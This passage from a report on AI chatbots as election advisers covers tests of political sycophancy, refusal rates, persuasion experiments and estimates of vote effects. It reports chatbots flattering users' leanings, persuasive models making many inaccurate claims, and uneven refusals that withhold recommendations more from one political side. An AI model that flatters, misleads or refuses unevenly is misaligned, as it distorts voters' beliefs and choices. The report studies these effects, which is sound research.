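| CDU/CSU | 54.7% | 63.4% | CDU/CSU |
| Greens | 63.5% | 73.0% | Greens |
| FDP | 53.3% | 62.0% | FDP |
| AfD | 43.3% | 54.6% | FDP (62.9%) |
| Die Linke | 58.8% | 69.2% | Greens (69.6%) |

Every introduction moved the answers 5 to 11 percentage points towards the speaker's party, but some of the model's original lean remained. For three of the six leaders, the answers still matched another party best, and the answers given to the AfD's leader fitted both the FDP and the CDU/CSU better than the AfD.

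This was probably not flattery. When the researchers instead wrote "You are Friedrich Merz", which asks the model to play the politician, the answers changed about as much. The model may have treated both sentences as an instruction to answer from his point of view. In the version published in 2025, Batzner and colleagues conclude that the results show steerability, meaning that added context can push a model towards certain answers. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, the same researchers discuss how hard it is to distinguish sycophancy from related behaviour without asking people to judge the answers. The usual definition of sycophancy, following the user's view even when it is objectively wrong, also fits poorly here because there is no objectively right answer to whether refugees should be able to bring their families to Germany.

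Questions of fact allow a clearer test, and chatbots have done well on some of them. ISD's 2026 test included leading questions, such as how many noncitizens vote in Ohio without getting caught. The chatbots refuted the premise in 91% of English answers and supported it in about 1% (Greenwood, 2026, *Voters Are Asking AI About Elections. The Results Are Mixed*). In Spanish, the figures were 89% and about 2%. But claims of election fraud are well known, and companies have strong reasons to train their models to reject them. A wrong guess about Lopez's housing votes is harder to catch, since the chatbot may find little about those votes.

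Flattery can also be subtler than agreeing with a false claim. Adam Johnson, the West Virginia voter who went through his ballot with ChatGPT, called it "a people pleaser" that speaks well of whatever the user leans towards, according to Tech Times UK's *Voters Are Turning to ChatGPT for Election Advice* (2026). Flattery may also build up over a long conversation, which single-question tests would miss. For *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) had AI programs pose as users with different politics and talk to ChatGPT and Grok, to measure how quickly flattery appears and whether it carries over into later conversations on unrelated topics.

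### What flattery does to the two predictions

A chatbot that only confirmed people's existing choices would not change the election result. If everyone in the earlier two-party example used one, 75% of votes would still be correct, and party A, the right choice for most voters, would still win with 51%. The argument that AI makes voters more competent would fail because the advice would be no better than the user's own choice. The argument that AI leads voters into shared errors would also fail, because the chatbot would not push them toward the same mistakes.

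If a chatbot flatters only some of its users, both effects weaken in proportion to the share it flatters. The more accurate chatbot in that example raised correct voting to 92% but made A lose with 47.7% of the vote. If it flatters half of its users and gives the others its usual advice, correct voting reaches only about 83%, and A still loses, with 49.3%. It would have to flatter about 70% of its users before A won again, and correct voting would then be about 80%.

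Flattery also preserves the errors that voters already share. If many people favour a candidate for treasurer because he looks competent, a flattering chatbot will agree with all of them. It may even make those errors harder to correct, because voters who feel confirmed in their views have less reason to keep reading. Tech Times UK reports that Rafael Batista, who studies AI's effects on society at Johns Hopkins University, warned that users may come away more confident without having learned much.

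Knowing about the flattery helps users only partly. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* analyses a mathematical model of an AI that has more information than the user and whose objective is both to be accurate and to please. In the model, users who expect flattery can discount the predictable part of it, but they still learn less because the AI's messages depend less on the facts. If a chatbot praises Lopez to her supporters whatever her record, even a supporter who knows this can't tell from the praise whether her record is good. Users who don't expect flattery mistake it for information, so their political preferences distort their beliefs about the facts.

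A chatbot can't confirm a choice that a voter hasn't made, so undecided voters are more likely to get the model's default answer, with whatever tilt it has. The voting questionnaire in Britain also moved undecided people most. Flattery may therefore protect the variety of opinion among people who had already decided, while a shared tilt affects those easiest to move. No experiment here has tested this directly.

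### Refusals

A chatbot can also decline to name anyone. In the Japanese test, GPT-5 Mini did so in about a fifth of requests, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 2.8%, GPT-4o Mini in 0.5% and the two versions of Grok never. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini refused most often when the profile contained no policy view. Refusing makes some sense when the chatbot has no values to match, but asking these voters what they care about would be more useful, since people who can't name an issue may need the most help. Sarah Cen, who led the 2024 study, similarly suggested to Kulp that chatbots start with a fairly generic answer and let the conversation develop.

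The models that did answer gave these voters very different advice. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini recommended the governing Liberal Democrats less than 5% of the time, about a tenth as often as the other three models. Refusals, which Miyazaki and Hall give as the reason, explain only part of these low figures. Among answers that named a party, the share recommending the Liberal Democrats was still only about 10% for GPT-5 Mini and about 14% for Gemini.

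Refusals affect the two political sides unequally if they depend on the user's views. GPT-5 Mini refused voters with right-leaning opinions more often than those with left-leaning ones, and its refusal rate for right-leaning opinions on foreign workers was 37.9%. The side that gets more refusals will make more mistakes than it otherwise would if the advice is good, and fewer if the advice is bad.

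To estimate the size of this effect in the two-party example, suppose everyone asks the chatbot and its advice lowers a person's chance of voting incorrectly from 25% to 10%. If it refuses 16.4% of people on both sides, which was GPT-5 Mini's rate for left-leaning opinions, A wins with 51.5%. If it instead refuses 21.1% of A's natural supporters, the rate for right-leaning opinions, A gets 51.1%. The average gap in refusals lowers A's share by less than half a point, even when every voter uses the chatbot. If it refused 37.9% of A's natural supporters, A would lose with 49.8%.

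Refusals can also depend on the question. When Cen and colleagues asked which presidential candidate best fitted various adjectives, the models more often avoided naming anyone for "weak" and "incompetent" than for "divisive", a word the models linked most with Trump. A rule against insulting candidates can thus protect one candidate more than another if the models apply it to only some insults.

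Wording probably explains much of the difference between the Japanese results and the Princeton ones, in which ChatGPT almost never recommended a candidate. The Japanese prompt required the model to write a party's name on the first line, while the Princeton test used an open question that ChatGPT could answer with a comparison. A low rate of explicit recommendations in one test is therefore weak evidence about what a more insistent user would get.

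### When variation breaks up a shared error

In a contest between parties, variation between users may leave the average slant unchanged. This happens if memory moves answers for Democrats and Republicans equally far in opposite directions and the two groups are the same size. Even if 60% of these users were Democrats, the average would move by only 0.02 standard deviations. Random variation does not remove a slant either, as Gemini's two runs on the German voters showed.

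In a race with one right answer, random variation in a chatbot's answers can help the electorate even though it makes the advice worse. In the treasurer's race, 20% of voters followed the chatbot, and the worse candidate won whenever it was wrong. Suppose instead that a random 35% of its users get the other candidate's name. The advice is then right 62% of the time instead of 90%. But when the chatbot's usual answer is wrong, 35% of its followers vote correctly, which brings the correct votes to 51% of the total, and the better candidate wins.

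Variation of less than 30% would not be enough in this example, and chatbots' answers probably vary much less than that among users who want the same thing. Memory shifted the slant of ChatGPT's answers only slightly, and a user's past conversations are unlikely to contain anything about the county treasurer. If the local newspaper has confused two candidates' records, every user may get the same error in different words.

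Differences between models could do more to keep voters' choices from becoming alike, but only if voters used a range of models. ChatGPT is by far the most used chatbot, at least in Britain, so its errors would affect more voters than its rivals' errors would. Different models can also lean the same way, as the Dutch and Japanese tests found, in which case switching chatbots changes little.

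## How far a biased adviser moves votes

A slanted answer affects an election only if it changes how people vote. Most experiments on this have used chatbots that researchers told to argue for one side. In a few, the chatbot seemed only to inform, which is closer to what happens when a voter asks for help.

### Chatbots that argue for a side

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots as campaigners before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. Participants said whom they would vote for, talked with a chatbot that argued for one of the two main candidates, and then answered again. The table compares people whose chatbot argued for a candidate with people whose chatbot argued for that candidate's opponent.

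| Election | Chatbot argued for | Difference in the share choosing that candidate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Harris | 3.1 |
| United States | Trump | 2.2 |
| Canada | Carney | 8.4 |
| Canada | Poilievre | 9.8 |
| Poland | Trzaskowski | 9.5 |
| Poland | Nawrocki | 6.3 |

These figures compare two opposing chatbots, so the effect of a single chatbot is smaller. After a conversation with a chatbot that favored the candidate, support rose by 2.1 points for Harris and 1.4 for Trump, and by 5.0 for Carney and 7.2 for Poilievre. The American effects may be smaller because most voters already had a firm opinion of Trump.

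*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test on policy opinions, in which 76,977 adults in Britain each talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 issues. On a 100-point scale of agreement, the conversations moved people an average of about 9 points towards the model's assigned position. This doesn't mean that 9% of people changed sides. Conversations with two OpenAI models were 41% to 52% more persuasive than 200-word messages written by the same models.

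The models were most persuasive when they gave many facts. Telling them to use facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, while tailoring the arguments to the person added less than half a point. Lin and colleagues also found that facts mattered in Canada, where the chatbot raised Poilievre's support by 7.2 points, but by only 2.5 when it avoided facts.

Models also made more errors when they gave more facts. When one version of GPT-4o was told to focus on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. For the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimated an effect of 15.9 points, with almost 30% of claims inaccurate. Telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive, so the false claims seem to be a side effect of making so many claims.

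But people were also bad at noticing false claims. In a later British study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The accuracy of a chatbot's claims had almost no relation to whether people thought it had made things up. The chatbots persuaded people more than professional canvassers and champion debaters did, but they only tied with coached debaters when the chatbots had to write as briefly and slowly as a human.

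Much of the effect wears off. In the 2025 British study, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month. The effects Lin and colleagues measured shrank to roughly a third after more than a month, according to a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. In the 2026 study, an average shift of 12.9 points had fallen to 1.9 when the researchers questioned people again five to ten months later. This fading matters more for a campaign that reaches voters months before an election than for a voter who asks ChatGPT about a race while filling in the ballot.

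### Chatbots that seem only to inform

In *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent, and persuasive*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) measured the positions of 31 models on several policy issues, then chose models with extreme views on particular ones. A model could be far to the left on immigration and to the right on policing. In an experiment, 1,500 Americans answered four policy questions each, some with one of these chatbots available and some without. The researchers did not tell the chatbots to persuade anyone.

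People were 5 percentage points more likely to give the chatbot's own answer to a question after discussing the question with it. The effect was 7 points on immigration and 8 on policing. Two-thirds of people's messages asked for information and only 3.5% asked for the chatbot's position, so the influence came mostly through what looked like ordinary research.

Any source of information might have produced some of those 5 points. People without a chatbot answered in about 16 seconds and had nothing to read, while those with one had to spend at least three minutes on the question. In the UK AI Security Institute's trial, a search engine moved opinions as much as a chatbot did. A comparison with search would show how much of the 5 points came from the chatbots' slant.

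In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) instructed GPT-3.5 to answer as a liberal, as a conservative or neutrally, without warning the 299 participants, all Democrats or Republicans. One task concerned obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. In the other, participants acted as a city's mayor. They divided money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services, discussed the plan with the chatbot, and then revised it.

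In both tasks, people moved towards the chatbot's side, even those from the other party. After talking with the conservative version, Democrats cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who talked with the liberal version raised education by 5.0 points and cut public safety by 6.6. On the two subjects that liberals usually favour, however, the liberal version had no more effect than the neutral one, which itself moved both parties to the left.

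Participants who noticed the slant moved about as much as those who did not. People who said they knew more about AI moved slightly less, though neither comparison was randomized. The hidden instructions made these models more uniformly partisan than a consumer chatbot is likely to be. Aldahoul and colleagues' 5-point effect is therefore the better guide to ordinary advice, but it concerns opinions about policies, such as policing, which can change without affecting the vote.

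### From a paid conversation to an election

In all these experiments, researchers chose the topic and paid people to take part. The conversations in the 2026 British study lasted a median of 14 minutes, longer than many people would spend arguing about housing policy with a chatbot if they weren't paid. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tested how hard it is to find willing listeners by showing 8,253 Facebook and Instagram users an advertisement offering a dollar for a conversation with a chatbot. This produced only 73 conversations in which the user wrote at least two messages.

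This obstacle applies mainly to campaigns that want to run persuasive chatbots, because voters who ask a chatbot for advice start the conversation themselves. But the other differences from the laboratory remain. Researchers usually measure opinions minutes after the conversation, before friends, news or the other side's advertisements can counteract its effect. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of a video advertisement's effect in a survey experiment would survive in the real world. The median answer was 14%, with a range from 1% to 60%. If 14% of a chatbot's effect survived, the 2-point gain for Harris would shrink to about 0.3 points, even if every voter had the conversation.

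That discount may be too large for advice people seek out, since someone who wants an answer probably pays more attention than someone waiting for a video to start. Participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments also knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025), and a voter who thinks a chatbot is neutral may be less guarded. But people in paid experiments may have been less attached to their answers than voters are to their votes, in which case the experiments would overstate the effect. Nobody has measured the combined effect of these differences.

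*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizable effects on actions such as signing a real petition. But Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note that effects on attitudes and behaviour can be uncorrelated. A model that is good at changing opinions may therefore be poor at changing votes.

### A rough estimate

Suppose a share *c* of voters consult a chatbot, a share *f* of those vote for whatever party it names, and everyone else votes as they would have anyway. If the chatbot's advice has a tilt of *t* percentage points towards a party, that party gains about

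*c* × *f* × *t*

points of the total vote. The table shows some combinations.

| Voters who consult | Of those, share who follow | Tilt | Party's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 10 points | 0.1 points |
| 15% | 5% | 10 points | 0.08 points |
| 15% | 20% | 10 points | 0.3 points |
| 50% | 50% | 10 points | 2.5 points |

The 15% comes from the caucusai poll of registered voters who expected to use a chatbot to learn about candidates. Only about 3% to 7% of adults asked a chatbot whom to vote for, so the first row is closer to current use of direct recommendations. The 50% in the last row is a guess about the future.

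The 10-point figure is Gemini's measured tilt towards the AfD, so it covers only one model in one country. The tilt is 10 points when measured against the expert model, but 14 points when measured against the AfD's actual vote in the sample. With a 14-point tilt, the AfD would gain about 0.4 points if a fifth of the 15% followed Gemini. About 0.3 points of that gain would come from Gemini's errors, and the rest from people moving to a party that fitted their stated views.

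The share of users who follow the advice is the weakest input, because nobody has measured it for people who ask a general chatbot for a recommendation. The persuasion experiments give a rough idea. A chatbot that argues for the same candidate to everyone in an evenly divided two-candidate race has a tilt of 50 points, so the 1.4 to 2.1 point rises in support in the United States imply that 3% to 4% of people followed, and the Canadian rises imply 10% to 14%. The British voting questionnaire immediately raised support for the top-ranked party by 3.7 points. If half the users had not already planned to vote for that party, about 7% of that half followed.

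By these comparisons, 20% is high and 50% is far above anything researchers have observed. But someone who asks "Who should I vote for?" is asking for a recommendation, so 20% may be reasonable for that smaller group. Applying that group's follow rate to all of the 15% who want to learn about candidates would exaggerate the effect.

The formula also leaves out turnout. In Lin and colleagues' US experiment, Harris supporters who had not been certain to vote rated their likelihood of voting about 5 points higher on a 100-point scale after talking to a pro-Harris chatbot than after talking to a pro-Trump one. Trump supporters showed a similar pattern. But stated intentions predict turnout poorly, and voting questionnaires have done little to raise it.

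### Compared with close elections

When one candidate gains votes directly from the other, the margin changes by twice the gain. A 0.3-point gain can therefore reverse a lead of up to 0.6 points, and a 2.5-point gain can reverse one of up to 5.

| Contest | Winner's lead (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| US Senate, Pennsylvania, 2024 | 0.2 |
| US president, Georgia, 2020 | 0.2 |
| Dutch parliament, first place, 2025 | 0.3 |
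| US president, Wisconsin, 2024 | 0.9 |
| US president, national vote, 2024 | 1.5 |
| Polish president, runoff, 2025 | 1.8 |

A 0.3-point gain taken entirely from the winner would be large enough to reverse the first three results, but not the others. The 0.1-point gain might just tie the closest contest, and a 2.5-point gain could reverse all six. These comparisons are only of size, and no evidence suggests that chatbots decided any of these contests. Close contests are a small minority, so even a 0.3-point effect would leave most election results unchanged.

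A minimum vote share for entering parliament can make a much smaller effect decisive. In the 2025 German election, the BSW fell about 0.02 percentage points short of the 5% it needed. If it had entered parliament, the CDU/CSU and SPD would not have had a majority together. If 15% of voters had consulted a chatbot, a fifth of them had followed its advice, and its tilt against the BSW had been only 1 point, the party would have lost 0.03 points. Gemini almost never recommended the BSW in Atkinson and Saproza's test, although they ran it after the election with a newer model.

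### The 2026 midterms

No published study appears to have linked chatbot use to votes in the November 2026 midterms yet. The Algorithms+Elections Project recorded ChatGPT's answers to users in the last days of the campaign, but not whether those answers changed anyone's vote. ChatGPT almost never recommended a candidate outright in that test, so if the test is typical, very few users received an outright recommendation they could follow.

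The University of Maryland's *VIOLETS* project planned a randomized trial of a chatbot in Montgomery County, Maryland, during the election. Because the chatbot is curated and the study is about how people find, understand and trust official election information, even a clear result would provide little evidence about whether Gemini or ChatGPT moved votes.

A 0.3-point effect would be too small to detect in election returns, which change for many other reasons. Comparing users with non-users would not work either, because the likely users were disproportionately young, Black, Hispanic and Asian, according to caucusai, and so would have voted differently from other people even without a chatbot.

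If a fifth of users follow advice tilted 10 points toward a party, that party's share among users rises by only 2 points. A randomized experiment would need about 10,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference in a race near 50–50, though recording vote intentions beforehand would reduce the number. The BallotBot experiment, in which an informative chatbot had no clear effect on votes, had at most 262 reported votes on each measure.

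### What could reduce the effect

Rival chatbots reduce the effect if they lean in different directions. If three-quarters of users have a chatbot with a 10-point tilt towards a party and the rest have one with an equal tilt against it, the average tilt is 5 points towards the party. The party then gains half as much as it would if everyone used the first chatbot. But in the Dutch and Japanese tests, chatbots from different companies favoured the same parties, so competition may reduce the effect by much less.

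Firm partisans are hard to move, and the British questionnaire had almost no effect on people who had already chosen. The share of voters who follow the adviser already allows for this, so subtracting partisans from it would count them twice. It is unclear whether political interest protects people, because Aldahoul and colleagues found no difference in the effect between people who followed politics closely and those who did not.

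Other media give voters many chances to hear the opposite case, and the laboratory effects faded, which shows how much of a chatbot's influence can wear off. This protection is weakest for voters who decide late. It also depends on the other media being less slanted than the chatbot, or slanted the other way. A voter who replaces a partisan television channel with a chatbot may get less biased advice than before.

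Warnings could help too. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), ChatGPT was less persuasive when people had first read that it favoured the other party. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found a similar reduction when chatbots disclosed that they intended to persuade. In Fisher and colleagues' study, noticing the bias did not reduce its influence on participants, perhaps because an explicit warning before a conversation makes people more cautious than a suspicion they form during it. A warning about intent would not suit a consumer chatbot whose bias is unintended, but a published measure of that bias might.

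### Why small races and primaries are more exposed

In low-information races, the share of voters who ask a chatbot, the share who follow its advice, and the tilt of that advice are all probably larger. Voters already say they use chatbots most for local contests. They know less about the candidates in these races, so more of them are likely to follow the advice. The tilt can also be much larger, because a chatbot asked about a county judge may recommend the same candidate to everyone, whatever their values.

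If 5% of voters in an otherwise tied two-candidate race ask a chatbot that always names the same candidate, and half of them follow its advice, that candidate gains 1.25 points and wins by 2.5. If 15% ask, the gain is 3.75 points. The shares who ask and follow are assumptions, but the example shows how a small group of users could matter more in a judge's race than a much larger group in a presidential one. The chatbot may also be right about the judge, in which case the extra votes help the better candidate.

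Primaries are similarly vulnerable because every candidate shares the party label. A voter who would never leave the party may switch easily between two of its candidates. In a crowded field, a shift of a few points can also decide who reaches the next round, as Mia Taylor feared in Los Angeles.

The experiments offer some indirect support. Fisher and colleagues found effects on topics most participants knew little about. In the 2026 British study, AI's advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. Those figures only compare AI with humans, though, and neither study involved a local election.
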